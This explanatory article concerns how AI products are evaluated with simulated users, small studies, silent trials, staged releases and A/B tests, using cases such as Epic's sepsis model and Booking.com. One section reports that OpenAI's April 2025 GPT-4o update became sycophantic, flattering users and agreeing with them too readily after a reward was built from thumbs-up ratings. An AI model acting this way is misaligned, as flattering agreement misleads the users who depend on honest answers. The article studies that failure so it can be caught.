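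If 20% of real customers' messages and 60% of simulated ones contained a polite phrase, the similarity would be 100 × 2 × 20 / 80 = 50. Three separate groups of people did every task, so the researchers could also measure how closely people match each other. For each measure, the table compares that similarity with the score of the best of the 16 simulators in Zhou and colleagues' main results.

| Measure | People compared with other people | Best simulator compared with people |
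|---|---|---|
| Style of communication | 87.4 | 60.8 |
| Amount of information per message | 97.9 | 88.9 |
| Asking for clarification | 88.0 | 83.1 |
| Reaction to the agent's mistakes | 93.5 | 88.1 |
| Ratings of the conversation | 97.4 | 78.3 |
| Average error in the agent's success rate (lower is better) | 8.1 points | 9.6 points |

Agreement is best in the last row. With GPT-4o as the customer, the agent's success rate differed from its rate with people by about as much as it differed between groups of people. No simulator was best on every measure. The best overall score was 76.0 out of 100, compared with 92.7 for people, and GPT-5.1's success rates were off by 17.2 points.

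The simulators were too cooperative and too alike. They gave all the details at the start and rarely seemed unsure. Real customers complained when the agent made a mistake, but the simulators quietly tried something else. They also rated the agent too highly, with GPT-5.1's overall ratings exceeding people's by 18% of the scale. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers, and four models trained specifically to imitate people scored between 46.9 and 67.2 overall.

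In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept the agent the same and changed only the model simulating the customer. The agent's success rate on the shop's tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%, so a team could appear to have improved its agent by switching simulators.

They then gave 18 of the tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The tasks had six levels of difficulty, based on how many of the agent's five runs with a simulated customer had succeeded, from none to all five. The agent's average success rate with simulated customers was therefore 50%, and with US participants it was 45.2%. Within the levels, however, the rates differed by an average of 15.1 points. On tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers,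 it succeeded with people 39.0% of the time.

Chance may explain part of the gap at the hardest level. If the agent completes a task one time in five on average, it will still fail all five runs about a third of the time, making the task look impossible. Chance can't easily explain the 21-point drop at the 60% level, although that level had only three tasks.

The simulated average also hid a difference between dialects. Among US participants, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, so a forecast of 50% would have been about 11 points too high for the second group. The gap was nearly 19 points among people aged 55 and over, though only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English were in that age group. Differences between young adults in different countries were smaller and not statistically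 significant.

In the medical study, simulated patients were also a poor guide to how real people would do. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with language models, the models named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, while real people did so in fewer than 34.5%. The simulated patients also varied far too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, either all ten chose the right course of action or none did. How well they named conditions in each scenario did not predict at all which scenarios real people would find hard.

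Simulated users are still useful for deciding what to test with people. In *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs*, Bonin, Heuillet and Durand (2025) gave language models the past choices of users and had the models choose between recommended lists, such as playlists, on those users' behalf. They propose this as a way to discard weak candidates before a live test, and say that it does not replace one. They checked the models' choices against stored records of what users had done, so the method still needs to be compared with live results.

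The notification team could run a few thousand conversations between its assistant and simulated support agents overnight, to catch crashes, invented tickets and replies that break company rules. People should then read the failures, because the simulator will have caused some of them. A high success rate is weak evidence that the assistant is ready, since real agents will be less patient and less clear than simulated ones.

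### A small study before launch

The notification team wants to know whether its assistant helps support agents find the notifications that need action. A study of this kind could run as follows:

1. Write down the question, the main measure, the pass mark and the number of participants.
2. Try the study on a few people, fix the instructions, and discard their results.
3. Recruit people from the groups that will use the product, including the weak ones.
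4. Randomly assign them to the assistant or to what they use now.
5. Give them a goal and let them choose their own words.
6. Record what they achieve, then ask what they thought of it.
7. Stop at the planned number, or earlier if the assistant causes harm.
8. Read a sample of the conversations.

**Whom to recruit.** The team should recruit support agents at companies that were not in the pilot, including some who work nights and some with new accounts. Its own staff know how the assistant works and would phrase their requests accordingly. Participants should use their own accounts, with their real notifications and any stored history, because Wang and colleagues found that the account used affects the replies. The team should tell participants what the researchers will be able to read. In Wang's study, participants could choose to share the chatbot's stored memories for a small bonus.

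Seshadri and colleagues recruited about 40 people for each combination of age and dialect or country. The number that the notification team needs depends on how large an improvement it wants to detect. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates without and with the assistant, the number of independent sessions per arm (the people with the assistant are one arm and those without it the other) is about

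*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% false-alarm rate. Suppose each agent takes part on four mornings and the correlation between results from the same agent is 0.2, as before. The design effect is then 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6.

| Success without the assistant | Success with it | People needed in each arm |
|---|---|---|
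| 50% | 80% | 15 |
| 60% | 75% | 60 |
| 60% | 70% | 142 |

Thirty people are therefore enough to detect a very large improvement, but detecting a smaller one requires a live A/B test with many more users. Thirty people are also too few to establish that the assistant meets the team's 80% requirement. If the 15 agents who used it succeeded in 80% of their sessions, the margin of error would be about 13 points either way.

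The team should invite more people than it needs, because some will drop out. Half of those who started Wang's survey did not finish, partly because they found the chatbot slow. In a product test, people who give up out of frustration are among the most informative participants, and the team should count their unfinished sessions as failures. It should also compare the number of dropouts in each group. In Bean's study, 101 people left after starting the tasks, but the numbers were similar in all four groups, so the dropouts probably did not distort the comparison.

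The main measure should be what people achieve. At the end of each day, every agent in both arms could review the full list of their notifications and mark the ones that needed action that morning. A session succeeds if the agent had dealt with every notification they marked.

Ratings are a second measure. Zhou and colleagues asked people whether the agent had completed the task, with a separate answer for cases where the agent correctly explained that company policy ruled out the request. They also asked how efficient the conversation was, how much effort the agent's questions took to answer and whether people would use the agent again. The automatic database check was a poor guide to how people rated the conversation, so a team that records only one can't reliably infer the other. Good ratings don't show that the agent got the right result, though, because people may trust a wrong answer.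 One of Bean's participants explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

The conversations explain the failures. For each failed session, the team can note where the information got lost:

| What happened | Possible remedy |
|---|---|
| The agent did not mention covering for a colleague | Have the assistant ask, or read the rota |
| The assistant had the facts and left out an urgent ticket | Improve the model or its inputs |
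| The assistant listed the ticket and the agent overlooked it | Put urgent items first and shorten the reply |

Bean and colleagues learned a lot from 30 conversations, which one person can read in a day or two.

The team should fix the number of sessions in advance and not stop as soon as the results look good. If it tested for a difference five times during the study and stopped at the first positive result, an assistant that made no difference would pass about 14% of the time instead of 5%. Bean and colleagues published their plan before they collected any data. When a technical fault left some participants without replies from the chatbot, they had to change the plan and replace 98 people. They reported the change, so readers can judge whether it affected the result.

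The team may need to stop the study early to prevent harm. For example, it could decide to end the study if the assistant tells anyone that nothing is urgent while a security alert is waiting. The team would then fix the fault and start again with new participants, because the earlier sessions tested the old version. For the same reason, it should save smaller improvements until the study is over.

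## Trying the model on live traffic before full release

A study with thirty people can show whether support agents get what they need from a product. It cannot show how the model copes with every customer's data, or whether it brings a small improvement across thousands of users. Teams find that out on live traffic, and they usually limit the risk by taking three steps:

1. In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, the model runs on live inputs while nobody sees or acts on its outputs.
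2. In a staged release, a growing share of users get the model, and the team checks the results before each increase.
3. In an A/B test, the team assigns users at random to the old or the new version and compares what happens.

| Step | Can catch | Misses | Settle in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Missing inputs, slow predictions, an unexpected mix of users, low accuracy in a group | How people react to the outputs | Accuracy required in each group, length of the trial |
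| Staged release | Crashes, complaints, frequent serious errors | Rare errors, problems in small groups, small gains | Users per group at each stage, results that stop the release, who can stop it |
| A/B test | Whether the new version changes what people achieve | Slow effects, and anything the team does not measure | Main measure, length of the test, largest acceptable loss in any group |

A team can combine the last two steps by choosing the users for each stage at random and comparing them with everybody else.

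### Running the model silently

In a silent trial of the notification model, the product would run the model on every notification as it arrives, store the prediction and deliver the notification as before. Technical faults tend to show up first. The department field may have been complete in the pilot but blank for a customer who never filled it in, or the model may be too slow.

Speed matters more than an offline test suggests. In 2019, Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez described what the travel site Booking.com had learned from about 150 models. In *150 successful machine learning models*, a summary of their paper, Colyer (2019) reports that the company deliberately slowed its pages and found that a 30% longer wait reduced its conversion rate, the share of visitors who book, by about 0.5%.

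Booking.com also had a way to check models before the right answers were known. For example, the company couldn't know whether a guest would write a review until after the stay. It plotted how often a yes/no model gave each score. A smooth curve with two peaks separated by a clear low point suggested that the model could tell the two answers apart. The notification team could draw this curve for each group on the first day. If support's scores bunch around 50% while the software teams' scores form two peaks, the model probably can't separate the two answers well for support. Two clear peaks are much weaker evidence that a model works, because it can be confident and wrong, as the group-blind model is about support's build alerts.

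Measuring accuracy still requires labels, so the team should ask a random sample of recipients to label some of their notifications each day. Before the trial starts, the team should write down its length and the pass marks, such as 80% accuracy for support, measured on at least 36 agents. Two full weeks would cover every weekday and every night shift twice.

For *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2022) interviewed 18 engineers who run models in live products. One used silent trials to measure the effect of new inputs against the current model, and another used them to persuade product managers that a model was worth launching. But a silent trial cannot evaluate a recommender system whose predictions affect what users do next, because users don't see the predictions and so can't react to them. The notification model has the same problem. During the trial,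 support agents still see every notification in the usual order, so the team can't learn whether agents would stop checking the low-priority list and leave a wrongly demoted ticket until the next day.

### Sepsis alerts at hundreds of hospitals

Epic Systems' sepsis model shows what can happen when hospitals skip local testing. Epic, which makes software for patient records, released the model in 2018 to warn staff about sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* describes a 2021 study in which Wong and others tested the model on outside data. The model's AUROC was 0.63, it caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUROCs from different evaluations that range from 0.47, slightly worse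 than chance, to 0.83.

One suspected fault was that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics probably suspects an infection already, so an alert that depends on the order comes too late to help. The model could therefore score well on old records without being useful on a ward.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as a collection of decision trees that each hospital trains on its own data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems after the switch. The new version sent the alerts while the old one kept calculating scores in the background, so the researchers could compare both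 versions on the same patients.

The new version did better at every site, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. To make the sites comparable, the researchers chose an alert threshold for each site that would catch 60% of the sepsis cases in their analysis.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
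| Threshold score (0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Alerts that were correct | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The right threshold differs so much between hospitals that one cannot borrow another's. If Michigan used Emory's score of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. Even with the right threshold, the model would raise many false alarms. Out of 1,000 visits at Michigan, about 41 involved sepsis. The model would catch 25 of these, miss 16, and raise a false alarm for about 163 other patients.

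Following Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available yet, and left out patients who already met the criteria for sepsis by then. If those patients are counted as missed, the model caught about 42% of all sepsis cases at Michigan (0.6 × 0.7) and 54% at Emory.

The new version may look more accurate than it is because its results come from live use. The study counted a case as sepsis only if a doctor had ordered a culture and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order both. A silent trial avoids this problem. The effect was probably small in this study, because recorded sepsis rates stayed in line with earlier ones. The study measured accuracy and did not test whether the alerts improved patients' health.

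Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly introduce such tools without testing them on their own patients. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

### Choosing the size of each stage

Shankar and colleagues describe a typical staged release in which a company tests a model offline, runs it on 1% of traffic, checks the results and then moves to larger shares. The companies they describe had between one and four stages, and at one large company the process could take several months.

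Suppose the notification company has 30,000 users, of whom 3,000 work in support. A 1% stage contains 300 people, but only about 30 are support agents, fewer than the 36 the team needs even to tell an accuracy of 70% from one of 80%. The team should therefore set the number of users for each group separately, for example 270 from software teams and 100 from support. This exposes a larger share of the people for whom the model is more likely to fail, so the model should first pass the silent trial for support.

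A small stage is better at revealing frequent faults than rare ones. One engineer told Shankar and colleagues about launching a customer-service chatbot to very small percentages of traffic and watching the replies. When a product manager noticed something odd, the engineers added a rule to block it. For example, the model might invent a shop's opening hours, so they blocked suggested replies that contained a time.

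Before the first stage, the team should decide what will stop the release. For example, it could switch back to the old version if the model hides a security alert from anyone, or if support's accuracy falls below 70%. One named person on each shift should be able to make the switch without asking permission, and the old version has to keep running. Several engineers in the interviews kept an older or simpler model to fall back on.

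The team can stop the test at any time if the model is causing harm, but it should wait until the planned end before concluding that the model helps, because checking the results repeatedly makes a false success more likely.

### What a run without errors proves

If errors occur independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest error rate that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time is

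highest plausible error rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

In a service where an AI issues new prescriptions, a physician could approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review the AI's decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then check only a sample.

The table covers the case where reviewers find no errors. It also shows what they would know about a group that makes up a tenth of the patients.

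| Patients so far | Highest plausible error rate | Patients in the group | Highest plausible error rate in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 10 | 26% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 50 | 5.8% |

After the first 100 patients, the physician no longer sees each prescription before the patient gets it. If the true error rate were 3%, about 12 of the next 400 patients would get a wrong prescription. After 500 patients, the overall error rate is probably low, but the rate for a smaller group of patients could still be several per cent.

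Suppose the AI is wrong for 5% of patients in a group that makes up 10% of all patients, and makes no mistakes for the rest. The chance of no errors in the first 100 patients, about 10 of whom belong to the group, is then 0.95^10, or 60%. The chance of no errors in all 500 is 8%. If the group makes up only 2% of patients, the chance of no errors in all 500 is 60%. These figures assume that the physician recognises every error, so the real uncertainty is greater.

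In a pilot in the US state of Utah, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. Physicians verify the first 250 renewals in each drug class and then check a random sample of about 10% of later ones, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an account by the law firm Dinsmore. If they find no errors in the first 250, the highest plausible error rate for that class is 1.2%.

Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes the rule differently, as immediate review for the first 250 patients and later review for the next 1,000. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the program covers 191 drugs, so if the 250 is a total across all drugs, the average is only 1.3 patients per drug. Even the stricter version combines different kinds of patients within each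 class.

Sampling is also slow to reveal rare mistakes. If one renewal in 100 is wrong, reviewers have to check about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. If they check a 10% sample, they need about 3,000 renewals to draw from. If the mistakes occur only in a group that receives a tenth of the renewals, and one in 100 of that group's renewals is wrong, they need about 30,000.

Checking only the prescriptions an AI issues would also miss wrongful refusals. In Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), a reporter describes how Doctronic's site refused to renew a normally eligible prescription and offered a video call with a doctor. The refusal may have been right, because the reporter had refilled the prescription recently. But a system that refused too many people could still have a perfect record on the prescriptions it issued. The notification team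 should likewise check both the notifications the model hides and the ones it shows.

### Comparing versions with an A/B test

A staged release can show that nothing has gone badly wrong, but customers may behave differently during it for reasons unrelated to the new model, such as a holiday. In an A/B test, the old and new models run at the same time on randomly chosen users, so a holiday affects both.

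Suppose 60% of users currently deal with all their urgent notifications on a given day, and the new version raises this to 63% for software teams but lowers it to 51% for support teams.

| Share of users in support | Change for software teams | Change for support teams | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +3 points | −9 points | +1.8 points |
| 40% | +3 points | −9 points | −1.8 points |

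With one day's result per user, the test needs 11,520 users per arm to detect the average gain of 1.8 points at the present mix, according to the formula for comparing two success rates. About 1,152 of them would work in support, and 474 are enough to detect support's loss of 9 points, so the team would only have to report support separately to discover the loss. Agreeing beforehand on a rule such as "no launch to a group that loses more than 3 points" prevents a later argument about whether the average matters more.

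If the team checks twenty groups, one may well look worse by chance. The team could therefore choose two or three groups in advance where a worse result would be grounds for stopping, and run a second test if any other group looks worse.

Booking.com made its tests more sensitive by looking only at cases where the old and new models disagreed. Motohashi (2019) gives an example in *論文解説 150 Successful Machine Learning Models*, a set of slides about the company's paper. An old model is right 80% of the time. The new one corrects half of the old model's mistakes but makes new ones in 5% of cases, so it is right 85% of the time. The two models disagree in only 15% of cases, and users can't notice a difference in the rest.

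If the new model helps by 10 points in the cases where the two disagree, the average improvement over all cases is only 1.5 points, which would take about 44 times as many cases to detect. Since the models disagree on only 15% of traffic, comparing just those cases reduces the total traffic needed about sevenfold. However, the product has to run both models for everyone in the test.

The company sometimes added a third arm in which the product did not call the model. In the second arm, the product called the model but ignored its output. Comparing these two arms showed the harm caused by the delay from calling the model, and comparing the second arm with users who saw the output showed the benefit of the predictions.

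### When a better offline score helps users

Booking.com also compared offline and live results by testing proposed replacements against existing models that had already proved their value in live trials. According to Data Science Central's *Surprise*, the analysis covered 23 classification and ranking models, and most of the replacements scored better offline. The correlation between the offline improvement and the change in business results was −0.1, so larger offline gains did not bring larger live gains.

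With 23 comparisons, the standard formula puts the 90% range for that correlation at about −0.44 to 0.26. A modest positive link is therefore possible, but a strong one is unlikely. The company suggested several reasons:

- A product may already deliver nearly all the value that better predictions can bring.
- When two good models agree on most users, few people see any change.
- Very accurate predictions can unsettle people.
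- A model can improve a proxy label without helping the user.

In one case of the last kind, a model learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one a visitor was viewing. Visitors clicked on them, presumably to compare, but the growing number of similar choices made them less likely to book.

More recent results from Amazon are much more favourable. In *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) studied programs that rank search results. They compared 114 pairs of programs live by merging each pair's results into one list for each shopper and counting how many units people bought. They also scored the programs on about two million recent searches.

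In 101 of the 114 pairs, one program was significantly better live. The best offline measures, which used recorded purchases as labels, picked the same winner in 97% of those 101 pairs and in 94% of all 114. When the researchers used an estimated probability of purchase instead, offline and live results agreed in only 62% to 78% of pairs, depending on the measure, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

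The probability labels produced statistically significant offline differences slightly more often, for up to 99.4% of pairs. A clear offline winner can therefore still be the wrong choice. The 97% also measures only which program was better, not by how much, so it does not directly contradict Booking.com's correlation.

The online retailer OTTO looked for offline measures that predict particular live results (Wilm and Normann, 2025, *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*). Its researchers trained one recommender with an adjustable balance between predicting clicks and predicting orders. They then randomly assigned a fifth of users to each of five settings for two weeks, which produced about 26.5 million impressions.

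One offline measure was recall, defined as the share of clicked products that appeared in the model's top 20 suggestions. A 1% rise in recall was associated with a 0.9% rise in the live click rate and a 0.2% fall in the share of clicks that led to an order. Multiplying recall by a measure of how often the clicked products were ordered gave a figure that predicted the number of units sold. All five settings were of the same model, though, so the relationship may not hold for other types of model.

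These studies suggest that an offline test is most useful when its labels record the result the company wants, its data are recent, and the models differ enough for users to notice. Booking.com's replacement models often improved a proxy measure in a product that was already successful, while Amazon's best labels recorded the same purchases that the live test counted.

Many published results lack a live comparison. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 70% of recommender-system studies rely on offline evaluation. The notification team would be closer to Amazon's position if its labels recorded whether recipients had dealt with an urgent matter, and closer to Booking.com's if they recorded clicks.

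### A chatbot update that passed its A/B test

A live test can also approve a bad release. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, because it had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* reports that offline evaluations generally looked good and that the small number of users in the A/B tests seemed to like the model. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their main concern was its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

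Training was part of the cause. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* reports that OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. A thumbs-up is a proxy label, since a person may like an answer because it is flattering. An A/B test that also measures whether people like the answers will probably favour sycophantic ones too.

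Running the test on more people would not have solved that problem, because a short test can miss an effect that builds up over many conversations. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The company later added that, in some cases, the chatbot's memory of a user made the flattery worse, although it had no evidence that this was widespread.

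Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over its testers. That is easier to judge in hindsight. Testers who know a product well often dislike changes that turn out to be harmless, and a company that stopped for every vague doubt would release very little.

Testers' doubts can still lead to a specific test. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no pre-launch evaluation for it. When testers felt uneasy, the company could have written a few hundred prompts in which a user states something false or proposes a bad plan, then counted how often the old and new versions agreed with the user.

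The notification team could make a similar mistake if its main live measure were satisfaction. People may enjoy a quieter inbox for the first two weeks, but the customers whose tickets the model has hidden may not complain until the fourth week. The team should also count overdue tickets and keep a small random group on the old version for a few months after launch.

### What practitioners check and what they overlook

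The engineers in Shankar's interviews looked beyond averages. One sorted cases by the size of the model's error and built a separate test set for each group where the model did badly. At another company, three people met weekly to review every failed prediction, and analysts then collected more data similar to the failures. Some companies checked results separately for their most important customers and sometimes blocked a change that would have improved the average. One company had fixed rules that reserved computing resources for hospitals at the start of the Covid pandemic.

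With these methods, engineers learn only after launch about many of the groups for which a model performs poorly. Several engineers said they had not foreseen which groups their models would fail for. Engineers at one company each used a slightly different copy of the evaluation program, so their results were not comparable. Monitoring after launch was also difficult, because nobody knew how large a change in the data should trigger an alarm.

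In *Faulty or Ready?*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023) gave 18 practitioners a flawed model to assess, to see what they would notice. The model was supposed to tell blind people what kind of room they were in. In the scenario, an intern had trained it on bright, professional pictures from the web, but users would take their own pictures at home with ordinary cameras. The researchers included this mismatch on purpose and hinted at it in the instructions.

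Only two of the 18 participants mentioned that the model might fail on natural changes such as darker pictures. Several others said they did not worry about such changes because they would try to get representative training data anyway. Three quarters of the participants with moderate or extensive experience of image recognition discussed looking for hidden faults only when the interviewer prompted them. Most started with the errors in the test results they had been given, which came from the same kind of pictures as the training data.

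The participants also disagreed about when the model would be ready. Some wanted the highest accuracy possible, while others would have left the decision to the business. None had a precise way to judge how serious each kind of failure was or to weigh one against another.

Both studies are small and rely on what people said in interviews, and the second used an invented task that lasted about an hour. Practitioners might notice more in a project they know well. But *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (Côté, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2023), a broader study that involved interviews with 42 people, also traces most of the problems it found to poor tools, organisational difficulties or gaps in developers' knowledge.
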